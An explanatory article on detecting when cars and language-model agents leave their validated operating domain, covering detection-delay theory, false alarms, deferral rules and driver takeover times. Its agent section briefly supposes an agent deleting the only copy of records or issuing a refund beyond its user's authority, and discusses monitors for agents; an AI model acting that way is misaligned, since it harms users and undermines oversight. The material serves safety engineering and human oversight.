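# Detecting that an AI system has left its validated domain in time for a human to take over

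## What a validated domain is and what must happen when a system leaves it

An automated system's validated domain is the set of conditions and tasks for which tests have shown that it performs acceptably. Cars, aircraft, robots and software agents can all leave their validated domains, and many designs then rely on a person to take over. This works only if something detects the departure early enough and the person can still help.

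Suppose a car's driving system is approved for motorways in dry, clear weather. The driver has switched it on and is reading a book. Over a few kilometres the air turns hazy, and then the car enters fog. The cameras and software still work as they did ten minutes ago, but nobody has evidence about how well the system drives in fog, and the only person who could take the wheel isn't watching the road.

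The maker of a driving system declares in advance the conditions the system is intended for, known as its operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards. *Setting AI in context* (2022) quotes SAE's definition of an ODD as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", including limits on place, surroundings, time of day and type of road or traffic. The European aviation regulator EASA uses nearly the same words for machine-learning components in aircraft.

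A system's declared ODD can differ from its validated domain, which rests on evidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, but the model may never have learned it.

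Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, puts the idea into set notation. A list of attributes, such as road type or speed, describes the surroundings, and each attribute has a set of possible values, D₁ to Dₙ. The operational domain is every combination of those values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

A specification is a string of statements that must all be true, for example:

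(road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrians = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h)

The operational design domain (ODD) is the part of the operational domain (OD) where every statement in the specification is true. To monitor the ODD, the car measures the current values and checks the statements against them. The car leaves the ODD as soon as one of the statements becomes false.

Shakeri's example does not mention fog. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a specification allows every value of an attribute it omits, so this car could enter thick fog at 50 km/h and stay inside its ODD. If nobody had tested it in fog, it would still have left its validated domain, and a check of the specification would not detect this.

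### Who has to notice

What must happen when a system leaves its validated domain depends on its level of automation. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 to 5, three of which matter here.

At level 2 the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and is responsible for noticing the fog. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, which reproduces SAE's table of roles, states that the driver performs the whole driving task immediately "whenever required or desired". The roles describe what the design expects of people, so a driver who ignores the road still has the role of driver.

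At level 3 the system does all the driving within its ODD, and the driver becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may look away but must respond to a request to intervene. The system, rather than the driver, must now detect that the domain has ended. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) describes level 4 vehicles as requiring no human intervention within their ODD, and if conditions end the trip the vehicle brings itself to a safe state. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* makes the same distinction between features that require a person to drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety" and those that require it only "in order to reach your destination".

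The reader in the fog is therefore a level 3 driver. New UN rules still allow this arrangement. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported their adoption in June 2026. The rules cover features whether or not they need a fallback user, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT.

### The chain and its timing

After a car leaves its validated domain, several things must happen in order. A detector registers that conditions are now outside the domain. The detector may be a simple rule about visibility, a learned model or the system's own estimate of its confidence. The car then issues a takeover request, which UN rules call a transition demand. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane keeping on motorways, requires any on-board screen the driver was using for something else to shut off at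 that point, but this does not stop a driver from reading a paper book. The driver looks up, works out what is going on, takes the controls and slows down. If the driver does not respond, the car carries out its fallback, which the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre.

For the person to prevent harm, the delays have to fit into the time available:

d + s + h + a < T

- d is the detection delay, from the exit to the detector's decision.
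- s is the signalling delay, from that decision to the takeover request.
- h is the takeover time, from the request to the person's first deliberate control action.
- a is the time to act: how long before the moment of harm the corrective action must begin in order to prevent it.
- T is the time from the exit to the harm if nobody intervenes.

The time budget is T − d − s, the time left when the request goes out. It is shorter if the system fails before any harm occurs. Experiments on drivers measure h, and approval rules set minimum times for parts of the sequence. Satisfying the inequality is necessary but not sufficient, since a driver can take the wheel in time and then misjudge the fog.

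If the car waits w seconds for the driver to respond, and the fallback must begin f seconds before the harm, then d + s + w + f must also be less than T. A longer wait gives the driver a better chance to respond but leaves less time for the fallback. A system that can drive may also not be able to stop safely when something goes wrong. In an earlier edition of its standard, SAE International (2016) treated driving and stopping safely as distinct functions, and gave this distinction as the reason a level 3 system calls on a person.

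One term in the sum can be negative. If the car forecasts the exit, the request can go out before it happens. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) proposes a calculation for this. At time t the system uses the data so far, Dₜ, to estimate the probability that the conditions k steps ahead, Gₜ₊ₖ, will fall outside the permitted set 𝒢:

Pr(Gₜ₊ₖ ∉ 𝒢 | Dₜ)

Above a lower threshold the driver gets a standard warning, and above a higher one a critical warning.

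### Announced, gradual and abrupt exits

Some exits from the validated domain can be predicted much further ahead than others. The end of a mapped road is what Regulation 157 calls a "planned event", and the car has its location from the start of the trip. At 100 km/h, a request to take over three kilometres before the end gives the driver 108 seconds.

Suppose a load falls off a truck 100 metres ahead, which the regulation lists as an unplanned event, along with bad weather and missing lane markings. At 100 km/h the car would reach the load in 3.6 seconds. Braking at 5 m/s², the rate the regulation uses to define an imminent collision, takes 77 metres, so the braking has to start within 0.8 seconds. In that time the system would have to detect the load and alert the driver, and a driver reading a book would have to look up, understand the scene and brake. No driver can do that, so in abrupt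 exits like this the car has to brake by itself, and any takeover comes afterwards.

Fog usually thickens gradually, which makes it hard to say when a system has left its validated domain. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on image classifiers that shows the same problem. The model classified 94% of the original test pictures correctly, then 80%, 55% and 38% as their brightness was raised by factors of two, three and four. No single step marks the edge of the domain, so somebody has to choose a threshold. An early threshold gives the human more time to take over, but it also triggers takeover requests that turn out to be unnecessary.

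Gradual changes in the weather can also make a car's position unsafe without any change in its driving. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* considers a car following another. German learner drivers keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, so 50 metres at 100 km/h. When rain begins, the safe distance grows, and a gap that was adequate becomes too short. The car needs time to widen the gap, and the vehicle in front may brake hard before it has done so. Fraunhofer proposes comparing the car's braking capacity and the time it needs to become safe again with fixed thresholds, and starting a minimum risk manoeuvre if the car cannot meet them.

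### Leaving the domain is not the same as failing

A system can perform well or badly both inside and outside its validated domain, so an exit is not necessarily the start of a malfunction. The car in the fog may go on driving perfectly well, and it may also hit something on a clear day, when it is inside its domain.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) give figures for all four in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained a small vision model to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images. For the domain check, they looked only at whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within a standard approach cone. They counted a result as correct only if the model's box closely matched the runway.

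| Share of test images | Model correct | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | 64% | 16% |
| Outside the domain | 16% | 5% |

By these figures, the model was wrong on about 20% of the images inside the domain and about 22% of those outside, so knowing which side of the boundary an image fell on barely helped predict errors. A check that also covered weather might well do better, though weather doesn't cleanly separate the model's correct answers from its errors either. The declared domain required clear daylight, but the model still got about 71% of images right in the heaviest simulated fog. It got only 18% right under the heaviest simulated image noise, which the declared domain did not mention.

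In the two off-diagonal cells, the system is either outside its domain and correct or inside it and wrong. In the first case, an accurate detector interrupts a system that was working correctly. The second case is more dangerous, because a detector that looks only for exits will not ask a human to take over. This is one form of silent failure, and the system's own confidence may not reveal it. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out, an image can look entirely valid and yield a numerically confident output while the model has failed to pick up the features it needs.

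Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should detect errors directly. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the true one. This is the right target, but Ω(x) isn't available during operation. The car in the fog, for example, has no access to the true obstacle positions against which to check its detector. It can measure visibility, location and speed, so monitoring the domain boundary is practical even though the boundary predicts errors imperfectly. A more basic reason to monitor the boundary is that testing has given some idea of how often the system fails inside the domain, but no one has established the failure rate outside it, even if that rate might be low.

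### The same chain in a software agent

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can edit files, send messages or move money. Suppose a user asks one to clean up a customer database, and it finds records in a format that none of its tests included. The agent has then left its validated domain. A fixed rule, a second model that monitors the agent, or the agent's own judgement might detect this. The agent requests a takeover by asking the user a question, and its fallback is to pause.

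Few people write down the validated domain of such an agent, and it is not obvious what the description should contain. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that test results apply to a whole configuration: the model, the software that handles tools and permissions, the environment and the user who delegates the task. Changing the available commands can alter the results even if the model stays the same. If so, adding a new tool can take an agent out of its validated domain before the agent does anything.

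The timing also differs, because a car at 100 km/h cannot pause, while an agent halfway through a draft can wait all afternoon for an answer with almost no harm. If the agent stops before doing any damage, the user's takeover time hardly matters. But detection must come before the next irreversible action. Once the agent has deleted the only copy of the records, even an instant response from the user comes too late. Some pauses are also harmful, for instance if the agent stops with half of a live database moved.

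The difference between what a system can do and what it may do is also easier to see in agents than in cars, which tend to hide it. Zhu and Cai observe that a capable model may have no authority to act, while a weak one may hold broad credentials. They describe authority as ranging from recommendations, through reversible actions under approval, to direct changes in the world. An agent may be fully competent to issue a refund above its user's limit, but doing so oversteps its authority. Because the task is well within the agent's abilities, it would give a detector of unfamiliar inputs nothing to flag. The remedy is a permission check, which needs no estimate of competence. Cars have the same two limits. Regulation 157 originally capped automated lane keeping at 60 km/h and now allows up to 130. The amendment changed what makers could seek approval for, not how well any car drove.

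The evidence on whether the delays can stay below T in practice comes from detection theory, experiments on drivers, tests of detectors, experiments on agents, approval rules, records of use and accident investigations.

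## How early an exit can be detected in theory and at what cost in false alarms

Quickest change detection is the statistical theory of detection delay. It models a stream of readings that follows one pattern until an unknown moment and another afterwards. A detection rule must raise an alarm soon after the change and only rarely before it. For a given rate of false alarms, the theory sets a lower bound on the average delay of any rule.

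### Adding up the evidence

The car in the fog might measure the contrast of its camera image ten times a second. Fog lowers the contrast on average, but so does a stretch of grey wall in clear air, so a single low reading is weak evidence of fog. One of the oldest detection rules, the control chart that Shewhart devised for factories, raises an alarm as soon as one reading falls outside fixed limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain in *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) that this rule ignores all earlier readings and can be unacceptably slow to catch a small change.

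In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding the readings up. His procedure, now called CUSUM (for cumulative sum), does the following at every check:

1. It works out how likely the new reading x would be outside the domain, f₁(x), and inside it, f₀(x), and takes the logarithm of the ratio: ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)). The result is positive if the reading favours "outside" and negative if it favours "inside".
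2. It adds this number to a running total W, and sets the total back to zero if it has gone negative: Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)).
3. It raises an alarm if W has reached a threshold b.

Most readings in clear air lower the total, but the reset keeps it near zero, so an hour of clear air doesn't delay detection of the fog that follows. In fog, the total rises by an average of D per check. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two patterns, which measures how strongly an average reading from outside the domain indicates that the car is outside. At D = 0.1 a typical reading is about 1.1 times as likely outside as inside, and at D = 0.5 about 1.6 times. At D = 0 the two patterns are identical and no rule can tell them apart.

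Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out the main result. Let g be the average number of checks between false alarms that the designer is willing to accept. With the threshold at b = ln(g), CUSUM keeps false alarms at or below that rate, and after a change

expected delay ≈ ln(g) / D checks.

When false alarms are rare, no other rule can have a shorter delay than this. In the formula, the threshold is like a distance and D is like the speed at which it is covered.

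With ten checks a second and one false alarm per 10 hours, g = 360,000 and ln(g) = 12.8. If D = 0.1, the alarm comes after about 128 checks, or 13 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 355 metres. If D = 0.5, it comes after 2.6 seconds and 71 metres. The table also includes stricter limits on false alarms and a much weaker signal.

| Average time between false alarms | D = 0.005 | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 |
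|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 256 s | 12.8 s | 2.6 s |
| 100 hours | 302 s | 15.1 s | 3.0 s |
| 1,000 hours | 348 s | 17.4 s | 3.5 s |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens the delay by only about a third, because the delay grows with the logarithm of g. Halving D doubles the delay. A designer who wants earlier warnings therefore gains much more from a better sensor than from tolerating more false alarms.

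The weak signal in the table, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in the average reading, is an example from Xie and colleagues. It is too small to see in a plot of the data. In their sample run, the shift came at reading 500, and CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it would have raised a false alarm at reading 112. Both thresholds are far too low for a car that is allowed only one false alarm in 10 hours.

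### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the readings are independent of one another, given whether the exit has happened, but camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are strongly correlated. If the car drives past a grey wall for three seconds, it gets thirty low readings that amount to one piece of evidence, and CUSUM counts them as thirty. False alarms then become more frequent than planned, and raising the threshold to suppress them lengthens the detection delay. For the same reason, checking a hundred times a second instead of ten doesn't cut the delay to a tenth.

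Xie and colleagues explain that when readings depend on each other, the detector can judge each one in light of all the ones before it, and the delay is then about ln(g)/I, where I is the average amount of new evidence per check. The result keeps its form, but somebody has to know how the readings depend on each other.

The detector also needs a description of what readings look like outside the domain. Engineers can record readings in fog, but not in conditions that nobody foresaw. For those, the detector usually compares the readings with a family of possible changes and uses the one that fits best, which takes more computation.

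The basic theory assumes that the change happens all at once and that conditions then stay constant. In thickening fog, D starts near zero and grows, so the first seconds after the exit add almost nothing to the total. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about monitoring language models, whose inputs depend on what came before and may keep shifting after the change. It adds that earlier calibration guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt after an alarm.

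In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured how far the delay of real detectors exceeds the floor in one case, detecting when a language model starts to make things up. This is an error rather than an exit, but the mathematics is the same, with tokens (the word fragments a model produces) in place of checks. Itkin estimated D at about 3.5 from 33 measurements per token. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the floor is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

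The best detector took an average of 11.5 tokens to raise an alarm, counting only the 24% of cases it caught. When Itkin counted all the tokens left in the text as the delay for each miss, the detectors' average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Invented passages averaged about 11 tokens, so even a successful alarm tended to come when the passage was ending. The false-alarm limit was also loose, since the texts averaged about 120 tokens and it allowed roughly one false alarm per text.

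About half of the gap, or somewhat more on a logarithmic scale, came from the detector's score. It compressed the 33 measurements into a single number, which carried only 0.78 of the 3.5 units of evidence per token. Rescaling the detector's confidence could not recover the rest. Adding measurements with new information didn't help either, because the trained score did not capture that information. Itkin also notes that neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the true floor is probably higher than 1.3.

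The values 0.1 and 0.5 in the fog example are therefore placeholders. Theory can convert a value of D into a detection delay, but finding that value requires recordings from before and after a real exit, and a detector may use only a fraction of the evidence in those recordings.

### Why most alarms are false when exits are rare

One false alarm per 10 hours sounds tolerable. Whether an overseer will find it so depends on how often real exits happen. Say the car unexpectedly leaves its validated domain once per 100 hours, and the detector catches 95% of these exits in time. In 1,000 hours there are 10 exits and 9.5 real alarms, against 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

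9.5 / (9.5 + 100) ≈ 9%.

The detector is good by most standards, yet ten out of eleven of its takeover requests are unnecessary. If exits happened once an hour, about 90% of the same detector's requests would be necessary.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) is the classic treatment of this problem. Engineers had built collision warnings with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms would precede one. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that drivers dislike false warnings, so a low proportion of true alarms can affect how drivers behave.

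Exits are more common than collisions, so the problem is milder for takeover requests if every exit counts as a real alarm. But a driver may well judge a request by whether anything bad was about to happen. If one exit in ten would have led to harm, fewer than 1% of the alarms in the example prevent harm.

The delay formula shows how much longer detection takes when false alarms are rarer. For half of the alarms to be real, false ones must come no more than once per 105 hours, which adds 2.4 seconds to the delay if D = 0.1 and half a second if D = 0.5. For nine alarms in ten to be real, the interval must be about 950 hours, and the added delay is 4.6 or 0.9 seconds. The extra delay is worth accepting when the signal is strong. When it is weak, the total delay then exceeds 17 seconds, and some exits that the detector used to catch in time will cause harm before the alarm, so the 95% figure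 doesn't hold either.

A detector can also account directly for how rare exits are. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev's version of the theory starts from a prior probability that the change happens at any given check. Each reading updates the probability that the change has already happened, and the alarm goes off when that probability passes a threshold. At one exit per 100 hours and ten checks a second, the prior is one in 3.6 million per check, so it takes a lot of evidence to make an exit even as likely as not.

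### When a handover is worth its cost

A detector can be worth having even if few of its alarms are real. In the example there are about 10.5 false alarms for every real one, so the detector is worth having if answering a real alarm prevents more than 10.5 times as much harm as a false alarm causes. This assumes that false alarms don't make the driver slower to respond to real ones, which experiments on drivers can test.

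The formal study of such trade-offs began with classifiers that may decline to answer. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) traces the best rule to Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the classifier should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − c. At c = 0.1, it should decline whenever that probability is below 90%.

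Chow's constant c does not account for how likely the person who gets the case is to be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced it with the person's chance of error, to which a designer can add a penalty for asking. Without that penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. Low confidence alone is therefore not a reason to hand over. A model that is 70% sure should keep the case if the person has a 60% chance of getting it right, and a model that is 95% sure should hand it over if the person has a 99% chance. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the penalty for deferring as α × (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + β, where α weights the expert's errors and β is a fixed penalty for each request.

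Mozannar and Sontag argue that a simple model trained on its own spreads its limited capacity over all the cases. If it is trained together with the rule for deferring, it can defer the cases the person handles well and use its capacity on the rest. The model that works best with a person may therefore not be the one that is most accurate on its own.

In all of these rules the person answers at once, which a driver with a book does not. Let pₛ be the chance of harm if the system carries on, pₒ the chance of harm if the overseer takes over, q the chance that the overseer responds in time, L the size of the harm and β the cost of the interruption. If the system simply carries on when nobody responds, a request is worth making when

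q × (pₛ − pₒ) × L > β.

Say the car has a 10% chance of crashing in the fog and an alert driver has a 2% chance. If half of all drivers respond in time, asking the driver to take over lowers the risk by four percentage points. If the driver has just looked up from a book and has a 12% chance of crashing, the request raises the risk, however accurate the detector is. An earlier request gives the driver more time to respond and to understand the road, so the driver is more likely to take over in time and less likely to crash afterward. But an earlier request also rests on less evidence, so it is more likely to be a false alarm.

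The overseer may also not respond at all. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, with software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group in California. In their first design, the assistant chose once, either to decide alone or to ask the user and wait. This failed badly because a user who was out of contact could keep everyone else waiting.

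In the new design, the assistant plans a sequence of moves. It might ask the user, postpone the meeting if no answer comes, and then take back control of the decision. It chooses a sequence by weighing how good each party's decision would be, how likely an answer is as time passes, and how much the delay would harm the others. Slowing down a car is directly comparable to postponing the meeting. It increases the time before harm, and the car can do it before it is certain that anything is wrong.

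### A model of when to take back control

The rules so far treat each handover separately, but when an agent works on a project for hours, one error can lead to the next. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failing test edits the wrong file, and the output of that edit then misleads it again. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this situation, with a supervisor deciding when a person should run a project with AI help and when the AI should run it alone.

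The heart of the model is a Hawkes process, a description of events that make further events more likely. In the simulations, the rate of incidents at any moment is

baseline + (1 − e) × (sum of the fading effects of past incidents),

where e, between 0 and 1, is the effort that goes into checking. Checking interrupts chains of errors but doesn't remove the baseline. The supervisor sees the quality of the project and the record of incidents, and chooses how hard to check and how urgently to switch. The objective rewards good work and subtracts the costs of operation, checking, instability and each handover.

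Yan and colleagues first asked whether past incidents help to predict new ones. They fitted models to logs of coding agents and tested them on 78 further sessions, then did the same with 9,017 decisions from a benchmark of agents under conflicting goals. In both cases, a model with a memory of past incidents predicted better than one without. The coding test contained only 52 incidents, fewer than one per session, so it is weak evidence about how errors cluster. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

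They then trained a policy for the supervisor in simulation. Starting with the AI in control, the policy scored −93.6 on the objective, where higher is better, against −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. Starting with the human, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for never delegating. A policy trained the same way but without the memory of when incidents happened scored −97.2 when starting with the human, worse than never delegating.

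The best amount of human control depended heavily on how much past incidents were assumed to affect new ones, and just as heavily on costs. When the AI started in control and past incidents had half their normal effect, the human ran the project 0.9% of the time. This rose to 46.4% at the normal effect and 73.6% at one and a half times the normal effect. Raising the fixed cost of human operation from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal value cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A higher fee for each switch made the policy stay with whichever party had started.

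Nobody has measured these costs for a real project, and modest mistakes in estimating them would switch the policy from mostly human control to mostly delegation. A supervisor can use the model to decide whether to increase or reduce human control when errors start to cluster or human time gets more expensive, but not to determine how much human control a given project needs.

Yan and colleagues' model also assumes that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly, so it doesn't address whether detection comes in time. The model has no emergency override. A decision to take over only sets a switching rate ν, and the chance that the human has control within a time t is 1 − e^(−νt), where e is the base of natural logarithms. Yan and colleagues note that with detection delays, incidents could pile up before the takeover, which might make steady supervision more valuable than intervening after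 the fact, but they leave this for future work.

### What no detector can do

CUSUM needs a description of readings outside the domain. Out-of-distribution detectors try to avoid this requirement by learning from examples inside the domain and flagging whatever looks different. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied when this can work, and they extended the answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if some algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable error rate as it sees more examples from inside the domain, for any outside data within a permitted range.

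With no restriction on that range, detection isn't learnable, because the same input can occur both inside and outside the validated domain. A slightly hazy image might come from an approved drive on a humid day or from the first minute of fog, and examples of approved drives can't show how often it will be fog.

Fang and colleagues proved that the problem can remain even if the two sides never overlap, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and infinitely many different domains fit the same examples. If test drives recorded visibilities of 900 and 1,400 metres, we can reasonably assume that 1,150 metres is also inside the domain, because visibility is a single quantity that runs from low to high. Images have no such order, and Garov and Chaudhuri show that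 with two or more dimensions, even knowing that the domain has no holes or dents does not by itself solve the problem.

Garov and Chaudhuri also found that detection is learnable if a minimum distance separates data inside the domain from data outside it, or if the two don't overlap and the probabilities on one side vary smoothly. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude that detection is learnable for images when those outside the domain differ clearly from those inside it in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have properties like these. Even under their conditions, unless the domain also has a known maximum size, the number of examples needed depends on the unknown data, so an engineer can't determine in advance how many will be enough.

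These theorems rule out a universal detector, and Fang and colleagues advise designing different detectors for different situations. The theorems don't rule out a fog detector that engineers have trained on fog, and they don't apply to a rule that uses a map to determine where the approved road ends. They offer the least hope of detecting gradual exits into conditions nobody anticipated, because no gap separates the validated domain from what lies outside it and engineers have no examples of those conditions to train on.

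A detector cannot detect a truly abrupt exit before it happens, because it has only the car's readings to go on, and those stay normal until, for example, a load falls off the truck ahead. An alarm raised a second before the load falls is a false alarm that happens to come just before the exit. If there is a precursor, such as a strap visibly working loose, the detector is responding to that earlier change, and the exit was not truly abrupt.

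In the earlier example, the car has 0.8 seconds before it must brake for the fallen load, which is enough time for eight checks. To reach the threshold of 12.8 within eight checks, D has to be at least 1.6, and at D = 1.6 detection takes the whole 0.8 seconds. A large object in plain view may supply much more evidence than that. At D = 6, the alarm comes after about 0.2 seconds, which leaves the car 0.6 seconds to start braking. Shewhart's rule suits this case better than CUSUM because, as Xie and colleagues report, it has the highest chance of catching a change at the moment it happens for a given rate of false alarms.

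Even with a perfect detector, a vehicle would still need a fallback that starts without waiting for the driver. A software agent can often hold a risky command until the detector has finished, so a delay of a hundred checks adds only some computation and a short wait.

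## What driver experiments show about takeover time and readiness

Only experiments can establish how long a driver takes to resume control (h in the timing inequality). Most of these experiments use driving simulators and follow much the same pattern.

A volunteer sits in a car cab or at a desk, facing screens that show a motorway, and practises switching the automation on and off. The car then drives itself while the volunteer reads, watches a film or plays a game on a phone. Some minutes later, a tone and a dashboard icon signal the driver to take over, perhaps because two crashed cars are blocking the lane. Takeover time runs from this signal until the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Many research groups use these thresholds to distinguish a deliberate action from a hand coming to rest on the wheel.

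### What makes the average longer or shorter

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They took 520 mean takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 76 metres.

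Part of that range comes from differences between the tasks. In one experiment, drivers who had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers who had a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study to separate the causes.

| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
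| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

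The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Age made no clear difference, even though some studies compared drivers aged about 20 with drivers aged about 70.

A driver holding a phone or a paper book has to move their arms back to the controls before taking over. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this movement takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. They conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if a takeover could be urgent.

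Drivers given a larger time budget take longer to resume control, mostly because they have time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat before they touch the controls. A long takeover time is therefore weak evidence that the driver couldn't have responded sooner, and a short one may only mean that the situation was already dangerous.

Safety depends on the time left after the driver responds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and lists the results of an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), who tested four time budgets at 60 km/h. The last column shows the time budget minus the takeover time.

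| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.9 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.0 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.5 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.9 s |

The longest time budget gave drivers twelve more seconds than the shortest. The average driver took one second longer to respond, which left eleven more seconds to understand the road and act.

### Why the average driver is the wrong one to design for

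If a car allows exactly the average takeover time, a large share of drivers will be late. Liang and colleagues point out that takeover times are skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a minority taking far longer. In one of their examples, younger drivers who were reading when asked to take over in a situation with little urgency took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds.

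The slow end of this group can be estimated by assuming that the times follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that often fits reaction times. Its two parameters follow from the mean and standard deviation:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.79 / 3.61)²) ≈ 0.220, so σ ≈ 0.469

μ = ln(3.61) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.174

The time within which a given share of drivers respond is exp(μ + zσ), where z is 2.326 for 99% of drivers.

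| Share of drivers who have responded | Time since the request | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 s | 90 m |
| 95% | 7.0 s | 194 m |
| 99% | 9.6 s | 267 m |
| 99.9% | 13.8 s | 383 m |

A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put the 99th percentile at 7.8 seconds and have 2% of drivers responding before the request. On the lognormal curve, one driver in 20 needs more than seven seconds, which researchers commonly allow distracted drivers. About one in 125 needs more than ten seconds, the minimum wait that UN Regulation 157 normally requires before the fallback starts.

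Takeover times also tend to vary more in conditions where drivers are slower on average. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation. If a condition raised the readers' mean by a third, to 4.8 seconds, and their standard deviation in proportion, the 99% point would move from 9.6 to 12.8 seconds. The slowest drivers would therefore be delayed much more than the average driver.

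The real tail of takeover times may be even longer. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured takeovers without time pressure. Twenty-six drivers sat in a simulator at 70 mph, either watching the road or reading. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked them to resume control or told them they could hand it back. No hazard was approaching, and the experimenters told the drivers to comply only when they felt it was safe.

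*Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, reports how widely takeover times varied. The median was 4.6 seconds for drivers watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those reading, but the slowest responses took 25.8 and 21.0 seconds respectively. A lognormal curve with the readers' median and interquartile range would put only about one takeover in 100,000 beyond 21 seconds, yet one of the readers' roughly 300 takeovers took that long.

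Some of these drivers probably waited by choice, so the experiment measured how long they took to take over, which may be longer than they needed. For a planned handover at the end of a mapped road, the time they took is the relevant measure. Eriksson argues that carmakers should design for the whole range of drivers, as they already do when they size seats.

### How early the car should ask

The seven-second budget comes partly from a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, who tested five and seven seconds and recommended at least seven. An earlier study by Damböck and colleagues (2012) tested four, six and eight seconds. Of these, only eight seconds was enough for drivers to perform about as well as people who had been driving all along. Liang and colleagues note that Gold's drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation with seven seconds.

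Liang and colleagues propose that the car should stop using one fixed number and calculate a budget for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer covers errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre. Subtracting takeover times from the time budgets recommended in ten studies gives an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This figure depends heavily on which budgets the researchers happened to test, so it's a rough guide at best.

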